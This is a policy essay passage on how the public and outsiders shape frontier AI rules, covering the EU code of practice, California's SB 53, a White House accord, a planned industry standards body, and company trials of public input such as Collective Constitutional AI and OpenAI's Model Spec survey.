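The EU's rules are broader than California's. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and regulators can also consider how many people use it. Developers of such models must test them, reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Developers that sign the code of practice have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen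 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Because the code covers fundamental rights, a developer might have to report a discriminatory system in Europe but not in California.

Signatories send their full frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI. They publish only summaries, and only to the extent necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. European officials therefore see much more than Californian officials do, but the public has a weaker claim to see a framework in Europe than in California.

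Fines are far larger in Europe, at up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3 percent is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times the maximum for a violation in California. The Commission could not impose these fines until August 2026, a year after the duties began. EU whistleblower law also protects contractors.

None of this requires a company to ask the people at risk what they think. SB 53 contains no duty to consult affected communities about a framework, and the published summaries of the New York and Illinois laws list none. The EU code comes closest, since it includes surveys and community consultations, alongside literature reviews and expert interviews, among the methods a developer can use to learn about risks. A company can comply without using surveys or consultations, and one that does use them gathers information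 for its own assessment without giving communities a say in how much risk to accept.

SB 53 also prevents Californian cities and counties from adding such a duty. It overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 specifically on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, could not require them to hold a public hearing on their frameworks.

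### How a thousand people drafted the EU code

Outsiders had their largest role so far in shaping frontier AI rules when the EU drafted its code of practice. However, Article 56 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to invite model developers and national authorities to take part in drawing up a code, while it says only that civil society groups, academics and others "may support the process".

The Commission accepted applications from 30 July to 25 August 2024, when much of Brussels is on holiday. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations still joined the online opening meeting on 30 September. They included model developers, companies that build products on those models, groups representing authors and publishers, academics and civil society organisations. A separate consultation on what the code should contain received almost 430 written responses.

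Four working groups divided up the subject: transparency and copyright, the identification and assessment of systemic risks, technical safeguards, and the governance of risk inside companies. Thirteen independent experts chaired or vice-chaired the groups and wrote the text. Participants could comment on drafts and speak at meetings but did not vote on the result.

The chairs published three drafts before the final version. The first came out on 14 November 2024, and participants had two weeks to comment. The second came out on 19 December, just before Christmas, with comments due by 15 January. The third came out on 11 March, with comments due by 30 March. Such short deadlines can be harder to meet for a small charity, which may have one person covering all of technology policy, than for a large company that can assign several lawyers.

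In addition to the meetings that all participants could attend, the Commission invited model developers to separate workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs during each round of drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track corporate lobbying, complained in April 2025 that this gave large technology companies a structural advantage. The Commission had said that it held the workshops because developers were the code's main addressees, and that it would make minutes available to all participants.

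The Commission's argument has some merit, because only the developers know how their tests work and how long a proposed check would take, and rules that ignore this may be impossible to follow. But nobody held a separate series of workshops for the people who would bear the harm. The other participants can learn what was said from the minutes, but they can't respond at the time.

The option of refusing to sign the code may have helped companies more than the workshops did. The code is voluntary, and a company that declines to sign can try to show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's binding duties. The Commission wanted the leading developers to sign, which gave each of them bargaining power. The only threat civil society groups could make was to leave. The drafting continued after Reporters Without Borders left in March 2025 to protest that the drafts neglected the threat AI poses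 to reliable information.

#### What changed between drafts

The code's first draft listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. By the third draft, the chairs had moved it to a list of further risks for developers to consider. Under the final code, signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have much more discretion in deciding whether a model poses one.

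The resulting list resembles the lists companies had already written for themselves, which rarely included discrimination. This doesn't prove that the companies caused the change. A drafter could reasonably argue that discrimination usually arises in a particular use, such as screening job applicants, and that other parts of the AI Act regulate such uses. That argument became weaker when a 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk uses until December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). In the meantime, a person who loses a job because of a biased system has less protection than the argument assumed.

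The final code appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months late and about three weeks before the duties took effect. Many leading developers signed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty. A coalition of groups representing authors, publishers and other rightsholders complained that the drafters had largely ignored its comments. Some critics had wanted the code to require much less and others much more, so complaints alone don't show whom the drafters favoured.

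Judged by the five questions, the EU process did well on timing and on the importance of the decision. People could comment over several rounds before the text was fixed, on matters as central as which risks a developer has to examine. The process did worse on equal access and on power, which stayed with the chairs and the Commission. The chairs described the main changes with each draft, but participants could not expect answers to particular objections. The process also had little room for people outside Europe. The Commission designed the code to protect people in the Union, but it also affects how companies assess models they sell worldwide.

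### California asks for comments

California held a smaller consultation, before it had a law to draft. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill on frontier models, and asked three academic and policy leaders for advice on what to do instead. The resulting study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), sets out principles but does not endorse any bill.

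The group named 24 expert reviewers of its draft, nearly all at American universities and research centres. It then put the draft online in March 2025 with a feedback form and received over 60 submissions. Academia, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of these, and together they supplied the vast majority. This is a better balance than many consultations achieve. The group also received more than twice as many responses as Britain's nuclear regulator did in 1988, though still very few for a state of about 39 million people. The form was meant to gather views "from a wide range of experts", so an ordinary chatbot user might not have thought it was for them.

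Bommasani and colleagues were unusually open about how they used the comments. The final text, published on 17 June 2025, has a section that summarises the criticisms and lists the changes to each chapter. Commenters agreed that the amount of computing used to train a model is a flawed guide to its danger, but disagreed about whether to use it anyway. The final text argues more strongly against relying on it alone. It also adds material on internal use of models, constitutional limits on compulsory disclosure, and protection for whistleblowers who are not employees.

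The authors wrote that they held different views on many of the criticisms, but they rarely said why. In line with the form's privacy terms, they did not attribute comments to individuals. They gave "further review, feedback, and the rapid pace of change" as joint reasons for the changes. Readers can see that the text moved in a direction some commenters wanted, but they can't tell whether a given comment influenced it.

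Many submissions were about subjects the group considered outside the governor's request, including the use of AI in particular industries, its effects on jobs and education, and whether California had the staff to regulate it. The group summarised these comments as ideas for later work. Its focus on frontier models was a sensible reading of its task, but it meant that people concerned about deployment risk were commenting on something the group had not asked about.

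### From the report to the law

SB 53 cites the California report in its opening findings and adopts several of its ideas, including public frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protections. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the same sequence from the veto to the working group to the new bill. A few of the group's recommendations can be traced further, and their outcomes differed.

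The report recommended outside assessment, and an earlier version of SB 53 included it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described amendments that would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow. The final law has no such requirement. The report also recommended requiring developers to report incidents and allowing users to do so, and the law does both. Revisions to the report strengthened its discussion of whistleblowers who are not employees, but legislators then removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower provisions.

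The change affecting contractors was one of several late concessions. A California Legislature analysis lists others, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Legislators also dropped a duty to publish risk assessments of models used only inside a company, and instead required confidential summaries for officials. METR and Apollo Research have since argued for more scrutiny of internal use, so this was a significant loss for outsiders. The Assembly committee heard the bill on 11 September 2025, six days after the amendments. Anyone who had commented on the report in the spring would have had to follow the bill closely in the first week of September to object.

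Advocacy groups had a more direct way to influence the law than the comment form. Another California Legislature analysis lists three organisations as the source of SB 53: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. In California, a bill's source is its sponsor, and sponsors commonly help to draft a bill and argue for it. These three nonprofits may therefore have influenced the law more than the 60 or so submissions to the working group did. All three are American, and the process did not require them to show whom they represented.

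Some of the same experts worked on both the California report and the EU process. Rishi Bommasani was a lead writer of the California report, a vice-chair of the EU group on transparency and copyright, and an author of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Anka Reuel helped write the California report and was a vice-chair of the EU group on governance. Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung reviewed the California draft and held posts in the EU process. This overlap helped the two sets of rules fit together better, and developers cannot easily dismiss the authors as uninformed. But it also means that two apparently separate consultations relied partly on the same small group, and a concern that group overlooked could be missing from both.

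### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, exactly a year after Newsom signed SB 53, President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

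The accord asks developers of frontier models for four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and make sure they do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that these controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should check them too. A committee of independent directors should receive reports from all these people and see that the company fixes any problems.

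This is a reasonable design for a company that wants to catch its own mistakes, and the outside audit goes further than SB 53. But the reports go to the company's directors. The accord has no counterpart to California's public framework, and none of the four layers gives a role to users, affected communities or other governments. The accord also creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

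The signatories disagreed about how much they had achieved. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text mentions that laws or regulations may eventually make sense.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) considers this the accord's most important effect. Competitors who coordinate can violate antitrust law, and companies had complained that this prevented them from cooperating on safety. Austin thinks the accord works as an informal antitrust waiver that the administration can withdraw if companies use their meetings to slow development. The morning after the signing, the chairman of the Federal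 Trade Commission, who had attended it, revealed that his agency was investigating several of the signatories.

Austin's piece is an argument, not a neutral account, and its claim about the administration's motives is hard to test. Its complaint about procedure is easier to confirm. California's legislators at least held hearings and published amendments, and the EU published three drafts. But the accord came out of private talks, and the public first saw it when Trump posted the signed text on his social network, Truth Social.

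### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own permanent standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and reports that OpenAI confirmed the three companies were working on it. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported in September that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

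The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Its enforcement powers remain unspecified, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The companies had first wanted a body under federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. The order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李 (2026) in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. Both men later signed the White House accord, which gave the government no such oversight.

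As of September, the working group had not settled the membership rules or decided whether the authority would test models itself or leave this to the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to face assessment in the first round, and that some people in the industry feared the new standards would shut such developers out. This matters in the global South, where companies and universities that cannot afford to train a frontier model often build on open ones.

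The people being considered for its leadership were mostly American political and technology figures, such as Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Beth Barnes of METR was among the possible scientific advisers. The organisers had not yet approached everyone on the list. If Barnes became an adviser while METR continued to evaluate the founding companies, METR would have another tie to them to explain.

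The companies chose as their model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokers. Austin objects that FINRA's self-regulation works only because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it, and the AI authority would have no such supervisor. The commission's oversight also gives the public a say, because it publishes FINRA's proposed rules and invites comments from anyone before approving them. FINRA's by-laws require more public members than industry members on its board. The AI companies could adopt both practices without waiting for Congress, by publishing draft standards for comment and reserving a majority of board seats for people from outside the industry, including some from countries with no frontier developer.

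Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made a smaller promise in 2023, when they announced the Frontier Model Forum. They planned to consult civil society and governments on its design within weeks, according to Access Partnership's *Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic launch industry body for advanced AI*. The forum was meant to support research and share good practice. The new authority would have more influence, so the case for consulting outsiders about its design is stronger. None of its functions reported so far involves the public.

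The authority's standards could also gain legal weight without anyone voting on them. SB 53 requires each large developer to describe how its framework incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", and Illinois will need independent auditors from 2028. A private body that defines those practices and certifies the auditors would help decide what the laws mean in practice.

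## Company trials of public input on model behaviour

Since 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic have run trials in which about a thousand people at a time judged how a chatbot should act, and researchers tried to turn those judgements into written rules or a trained model. The trials worked well enough technically but have changed the companies' products very little.

### Ten grants for democratic experiments

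In May 2023, OpenAI announced a grant programme called Democratic Inputs to AI, to find ways for the public to help decide the rules that AI systems follow. It received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries. A committee of OpenAI staff and outside experts on democratic governance chose ten teams to receive $100,000 each. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes what they learned.

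One team, Collective Dialogues, had Americans develop policies for how an AI assistant should handle contentious subjects, including vaccines. Every guideline they produced had over 72 percent support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. But each session included a few people who believed it was always wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, and majority voting overruled them. Other teams looked for fairer ways to count opinions. Inclusive.AI gave people tokens to spread across several statements to show how strongly they felt. Generative Social Choice selected a few positions that together covered the range of views.

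Many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, so a single survey may quickly go out of date. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and most had serious trouble reaching people with limited access to digital technology. Rappler, a news organisation in the Philippines, ran focus groups online and in person but had difficulty transcribing them because speech recognition tools such as OpenAI's own Whisper worked poorly in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon.

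OpenAI's grants paid for prototypes, and the company did not adopt any team's policies as rules for its models. It published the teams' code and set up a Collective Alignment team to build its own system for collecting public input.

### Training a model on the public's principles

Anthropic went further and trained a model on principles that members of the public had written. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works to give people more say over new technology. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

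The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Participants used a version of Polis, an online tool in which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add statements for others to vote on. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Each participant had to cast at least 30 votes before adding a statement. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

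During moderation, the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything that a constitution could not change, which left 275 statements. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because the model had no way to report anything.

To choose among the 275, they used software that sorted participants into two groups whose members tended to vote alike. They then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of each group that agreed with it:

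score = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

A statement supported by 95 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other would score 0.76. One supported by 99 percent and 50 percent would score only 0.495, even though most participants would have agreed with it. The cut-off was 0.723, which gave the public's constitution as many separate ideas as Anthropic's own (95). If both groups supported a statement equally, about 85 percent of each had to agree for it to pass.

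*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) cautions that this process still involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects dissenters better than a simple vote would, since either group could block a statement, but it protects only the groups the software finds. For example, thirty wheelchair users spread across both groups could all object to a statement and hardly lower its score.

The researchers merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then used Constitutional AI, a method in which an AI model picks the one of two answers that better fits a written principle, and training steers the model towards answers like those it picked. They trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one with the public's principles and one with Anthropic's.

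About half of the ideas in the public constitution and Anthropic's constitution overlapped. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities. It also had more principles about what a model should do, while Anthropic's had more about what to avoid.

The two models performed almost identically on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, and people who tried both found them about equally helpful. On a test for social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias on all nine dimensions, and the improvement was comparatively large on disability. It seems to have done slightly worse on harmlessness, but the difference was barely statistically significant and implies that the standard model would win only about 53 of 100 comparisons. The public model was also more willing to state established facts. When the researchers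 asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

The comparison is good evidence that a company can use public principles without making its model noticeably worse. It is weaker evidence that the public controlled what the model did, because the researchers had no direct measure of how closely a model follows its constitution and left the model to resolve any conflicts between principles. Participants agreed on most statements, but *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledges that people who agree on a general principle may disagree about how to apply it. For example, people who want a respectful chatbot will differ on whether a particular joke is respectful.

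The public model was a research prototype. According to Anthropic's March 2024 model card for Claude 3, the company added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. The research survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that major developers have explored democratic methods but do not seem to have adopted them meaningfully.

### OpenAI's survey in 19 countries

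OpenAI said in February 2025 that it was running pilot studies with around 1,000 people and wanted much broader public input in future. Its *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, reports a trial that collected people's preferences and used them to change the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave.

About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, about a third of them in the United States and the others in places such as Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and the Netherlands. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 invented requests to a chatbot, on subjects where the best answer is a matter of opinion. They ranked four possible answers to each request and explained their choices. They also rated a list of criteria for a good answer and could add their own. OpenAI did not ask them to read the Model Spec.

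OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same sets of four answers by applying the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was particularly high on expressing uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

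The 80 percent figure is less reassuring than it sounds. OpenAI points out that the ranking model had already learned from human preference data, which probably influenced how it read the Spec, so it may have favoured answers that people like regardless of what the Spec says. The figure also depends on which requests OpenAI chose. A survey with more questions about politics would probably have found less agreement.

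#### How disagreements became proposals

OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into changes to the Spec. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and drafted new wording. The ranking model then ranked the same answers again using each draft, and OpenAI kept drafts that brought the model's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals, and a reasoning model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them.

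The researcher noticed things that the automated version missed. In one conversation, for instance, they inferred that participants would want a chatbot to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent. But one person can't read the views of a million people, so OpenAI expects to need automation if it consults many more people. It admits that the process may lose some legitimacy as a result, because people find automated steps harder to interpret.

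OpenAI then reviewed all the proposals internally, and participants had no vote at this stage. Reviewers weighed what participants wanted against safety policy, product changes already under way, and risks that the survey could not reveal. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can suggest changes to the Spec, and that a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final version.

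#### What OpenAI adopted and what it did not

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the study, gives one example of an adopted change. The Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content". The new wording allows political content for a broad or unspecified audience, explicitly including content about a particular politician, party or campaign. Both versions forbid content that exploits the characteristics of a person or demographic group to manipulate them.

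Many participants also wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI did not adopt this because it could enable large-scale, individualised political targeting. A large share of participants supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI had already intended to allow but postponed until it had done more work on safeguards. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes both proposals as rejected, but OpenAI refused only the first in principle. By mid-October, OpenAI had said it would allow erotica in ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to critics by writing that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). The survey may have encouraged the decision, but its influence was probably limited because OpenAI already favoured the change.

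OpenAI was probably right to refuse tailored political content. Participants judged single answers to single users, and nobody asked them to consider millions of personalised messages during an election. The result on erotica has the same weakness, since OpenAI notes that people judged it without considering children's safety or emotional dependence on a chatbot. A survey that described these dangers and then asked again would give better evidence of what people want.

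#### Who was missing

Participants had to be able to read English, although they could write their explanations in their own language. OpenAI names this requirement as a source of bias, and had known about the problem since its grant teams reported trouble with language and internet access 19 months earlier. Someone in Dhaka who uses ChatGPT in Bengali and reads no English, for example, could not have taken part. Such users are the most likely to notice when a rule written in California works badly elsewhere.

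OpenAI also chose the requests that participants judged, so they could not raise subjects OpenAI had overlooked. Anthropic's participants had more freedom to raise subjects through Polis, although moderators removed what they considered out of scope. Finally, OpenAI did not show participants the finished proposals to check that it had understood their views. Doing so would have been easy, since most of them later returned for a follow-up study.

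### CoVal, a public record of disagreement

OpenAI released more of the survey data in January 2026. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria for good answers. Participants wrote some of the criteria, and OpenAI supplied the rest. The criteria help explain why people ranked one answer above another.

The full version of the dataset keeps criteria that contradict each other. The researchers also made a shorter version with up to four popular and compatible criteria for each request. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted the answer to leave out moral and religious commentary, while others wanted it to explain the Islamic context. The shorter version keeps the criteria for a neutral tone, cited facts, simple analogies and a mention of gender equality, but drops the Islamic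 context. That may be a sensible compromise, but the participants were people who read English, and Senegal's official language is French.

Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version often reflects the dominant views in the pool. On average, about 17 people judged each request, which is fewer than one for each of the 19 countries. The data can therefore show broad patterns but almost nothing about how people in a given country, such as Kenya, would want a chatbot to answer a particular question.

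The researchers tested whether the criteria could predict people's preferences for new answers. They brought back 685 of the original participants and recruited 297 new ones from 31 countries. The criteria predicted individual preferences poorly. People preferred the answer that better met the criteria a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The criteria predicted the group's average view fairly well, matching it on about three-quarters of the comparisons.

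OpenAI's GPT-5 models generally met about two of the four criteria in the short version of CoVal. Hitzig and colleagues do not consider this a failure, because some popular criteria may conflict with safety or intellectual freedom. They present CoVal as a research tool. It is useful to outsiders mainly because they can reanalyse the data and challenge OpenAI's interpretation.

OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that it was still investing in collective alignment. It said many changes to the Spec had come from public feedback, including comments sent through online forms, but did not say how much influence any one source had.

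### Experts on Claude's constitution, and Microsoft's draft

Anthropic took a different approach to the constitution it published in January 2026. Amanda Askell, who leads the company's work on Claude's character, wrote most of it, and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts, according to the acknowledgements in *Claude's Constitution* (2026). Several Claude models commented on drafts and sometimes supplied first-draft text.

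The Decoder reported that Anthropic also sought feedback from outside experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology. Willison (2026) counted fifteen outside reviewers in the acknowledgements, including two Catholic clergy: a pastor in Los Altos, California, with a master's degree in computer science, and an Irish bishop with a background in moral theology. Such people can improve a long philosophical text in ways that a vote on short statements cannot. But Anthropic chose them, and they do not represent Claude's users.

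Anthropic expects to keep consulting experts about future versions of Claude's constitution, according to TechInformed. It also hopes to develop "more formal mechanisms" for hearing Claude's view of the document. People who use Claude, or whose employers and governments use it, have at least as strong a claim to a formal way of commenting as Claude does. Lawfare asked which outsiders may help shape the constitution and said it was unclear what the document means for the average person.

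Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct is at an earlier stage. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the company released the draft in September 2026, had not yet used it in training, and plans a revised version to guide development from 2027. Outside comments could therefore still change the code before Microsoft uses it in training. The draft ranks human control above finishing a task, and users may disagree about how much usefulness to give up for that control.

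### The trials judged by the five questions

| Trial | Who took part | Stage | Decision | Power | Answer from the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Inputs to AI | People recruited by ten teams | Before any product decision | Sample policies and ways of consulting | None over products | Published lessons and code |
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 American adults | Before training | Principles for a research model | Votes selected the principles, under the researchers' rules | Published data and results |
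| OpenAI's 2025 survey | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | After the Spec was in use | Changes to the Model Spec | Advice | Reported which proposals it adopted or set aside |
| Anthropic's 2026 constitution | Fifteen named outside reviewers | During drafting | The text for Claude | Advice | Thanked reviewers by name |

People had the most power in Collective Constitutional AI, where the stakes were lowest because nobody planned to sell the model. The reviewers of Claude's constitution could comment on a document that shapes a major product, but there were only fifteen of them, and Anthropic chose them. OpenAI's survey came closest to combining a broad group of people with a real decision. OpenAI also responded well, giving reasons for setting popular proposals aside and releasing data that critics can use against it. This went beyond the token consultation Arnstein described but fell far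 short of a partnership.

*Living constitutions* (2026) argues that company models cannot have the democratic legitimacy of "sovereign" models, which governments build for public use. It proposes that citizens repeatedly draft, test, criticise and revise the constitution of such a model. Repeating the process would help account for changes in opinion, which the grant teams found happen quickly. A public mandate would also make it harder for the developer to ignore the results. But one country's mandate covers only its own citizens, and most countries will keep using models from elsewhere, so their people will still need a way to influence OpenAI or Anthropic.

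### Could the same methods cover risk tolerance?

None of these trials asked people to set a capability threshold or a risk tolerance. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their work did not address a company's governance decisions, and worry that it could distract from them. OpenAI's survey left out the Preparedness Framework. Its requests touched on safety, since they drew on twelve Model Spec principles, one of which limits dangerous help, but participants judged only a chatbot's answers.

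The nearest precedent is an exercise the Collective Intelligence Project ran for OpenAI in 2023. *Positive Alignment* reports that roughly a thousand people ranked AI risks and priorities for governing them. They were concerned about misuse and relying too much on AI, and they wanted regulation. Such a ranking could help a company choose which harms to include in its framework, but it would not measure how much of each harm people would accept.

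Voting on separate statements would work badly for risk tolerance because it hides trade-offs. Suppose 90 percent of each opinion group agreed both that companies should never release dangerous models and that new medical tools should reach patients quickly. Both statements would score 0.81 and enter the constitution, but they would not help a company decide whether to release a model that could help design both medicines and toxins.

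OpenAI's ranking method is more promising. Participants could rank four decisions about a new model instead of four chatbot answers. The decisions could be to release the model to everyone, release it only to vetted laboratories, wait six months for better safeguards, or not release it. Each participant would read a description of the expected benefits and an estimate of the risk. Researchers could give different participants different estimates to find the risk level above which most would not choose release. If most accepted a 1-in-a-million yearly risk of a disaster that killed a thousand people, but not a 1-in-100,000 risk, the company could compare its own limit with this rough public one.

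The answers to such a survey might depend heavily on how researchers presented the numbers, because most people have little feeling for the difference between two very small probabilities. Participants would also need to say what a company should do when experts' estimates conflict, which takes more time and discussion than ranking chatbot answers. Deliberative forums, some of which companies have sponsored, allow more of both.

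Capability thresholds are more technical, but the public could still help interpret their vaguest words, such as "significantly help" in Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. Without giving dangerous details, researchers could describe cases such as a model that cuts a novice's work on one step from six months to two weeks, and ask whether that counts as significant. Specialists would still have to establish what the model can do. Huang and colleagues suggest using concrete cases in a similar way for rules on behaviour, where general principles are too vague.

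A bigger obstacle is that companies seem least willing to let the public influence the decisions that matter most. The Model Spec gives its rules different levels of authority, and the top level, which no user or developer can override, includes the rules against contributing to catastrophic harm. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt public proposals that would change higher-level rules. Caution is reasonable because a popular mistake about bioweapons could be disastrous, but that is mainly a reason not to let a survey loosen a safeguard. Letting the public tighten one would be much less dangerous. A company could promise in advance that if most participants wanted a stricter limit than its own, it would either adopt that limit or publish its reasons for refusing before it released the next model.

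## Opinion surveys and citizens' assemblies

OpenAI and Anthropic chose most of what participants discussed in their trials, and neither asked how much catastrophic risk people would accept. Pollsters, universities and a county government in Washington State have also asked the public about AI, using methods that produce quite different kinds of evidence.

An opinion poll records the views people already hold. In a deliberative poll, a sample of people answers the same questions before and after reading balanced briefings, talking in small groups and questioning experts. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method, and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab now runs it. A citizens' assembly is smaller and slower than a deliberative poll, and its members have to agree on recommendations. Claudia Chwalisz, who founded the democracy organisation DemNext, argued on the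 podcast Denizen that people chosen by lot can focus on the public good because they don't have to worry about re-election.

| | Opinion poll | Deliberative poll | Citizens' assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Often 1,000 people or more, sampled to match a population | Usually a few hundred or more, sampled in a similar way | Often 30 to 150 people, chosen by lot and balanced by age, sex and other traits |
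| Information | Whatever the question contains | Briefings and experts who disagree | Experts, documents and long discussion |
| Time | Minutes | Hours, or a weekend | Several days or weekends |
| Output | Percentages | Percentages before and after discussion | Recommendations, with reasons and votes |
| Best evidence of | What people think now | What they might think if they knew more | What a varied group can agree on |

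The number of participants limits how precisely each method can measure public opinion. For a simple random sample of n people who are evenly split on a question, the margin of error is about 0.98/√n, or 3 percentage points for 1,000 people and 18 points for 29. If half of a 29-person assembly backed a proposal, support among the public could easily be a third or two-thirds. An assembly's votes are therefore poor estimates of public opinion, and the reasons its members give are more useful.

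### What Americans tell pollsters

In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 percent of American adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed it. The wording matters because it mentions a drawback. Given four options for the pace of development, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

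Other pollsters found similar majorities with different questions. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a survey by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) and the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) report answers to questions about specific rules. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) describes a Fox News poll in which voters had to choose between caution and speed.

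| Poll | Date | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 adults, ±3.5 points | 86% for independent safety standards, even if AI slows down |
| Labow, for AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults, ±2.9 points | 64% say AI is developing too quickly, 8% too slowly |
| Verasight | Published 13 July 2026 | 1,690 adults, ±2.8 points | 89% for publishing safety test results, 89% for independent review, 80% for federal power to block a risky system |
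| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | 86% for a guaranteed off switch on the most powerful systems |
| Balara, for Fox News | Published 18 December 2025 | Registered voters | 8 in 10 for a careful approach, 2 in 10 for rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China |

Support crosses party lines but varies in strength. In the AP-NORC survey, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) reports distrust of large technology companies in both parties. People are also suspicious of rules the industry writes for itself. Verasight found that 43 percent expected industry-drafted regulations mainly to benefit the companies, while 9 percent expected them mainly to protect the public. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are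 planning is likely to meet the same suspicion.

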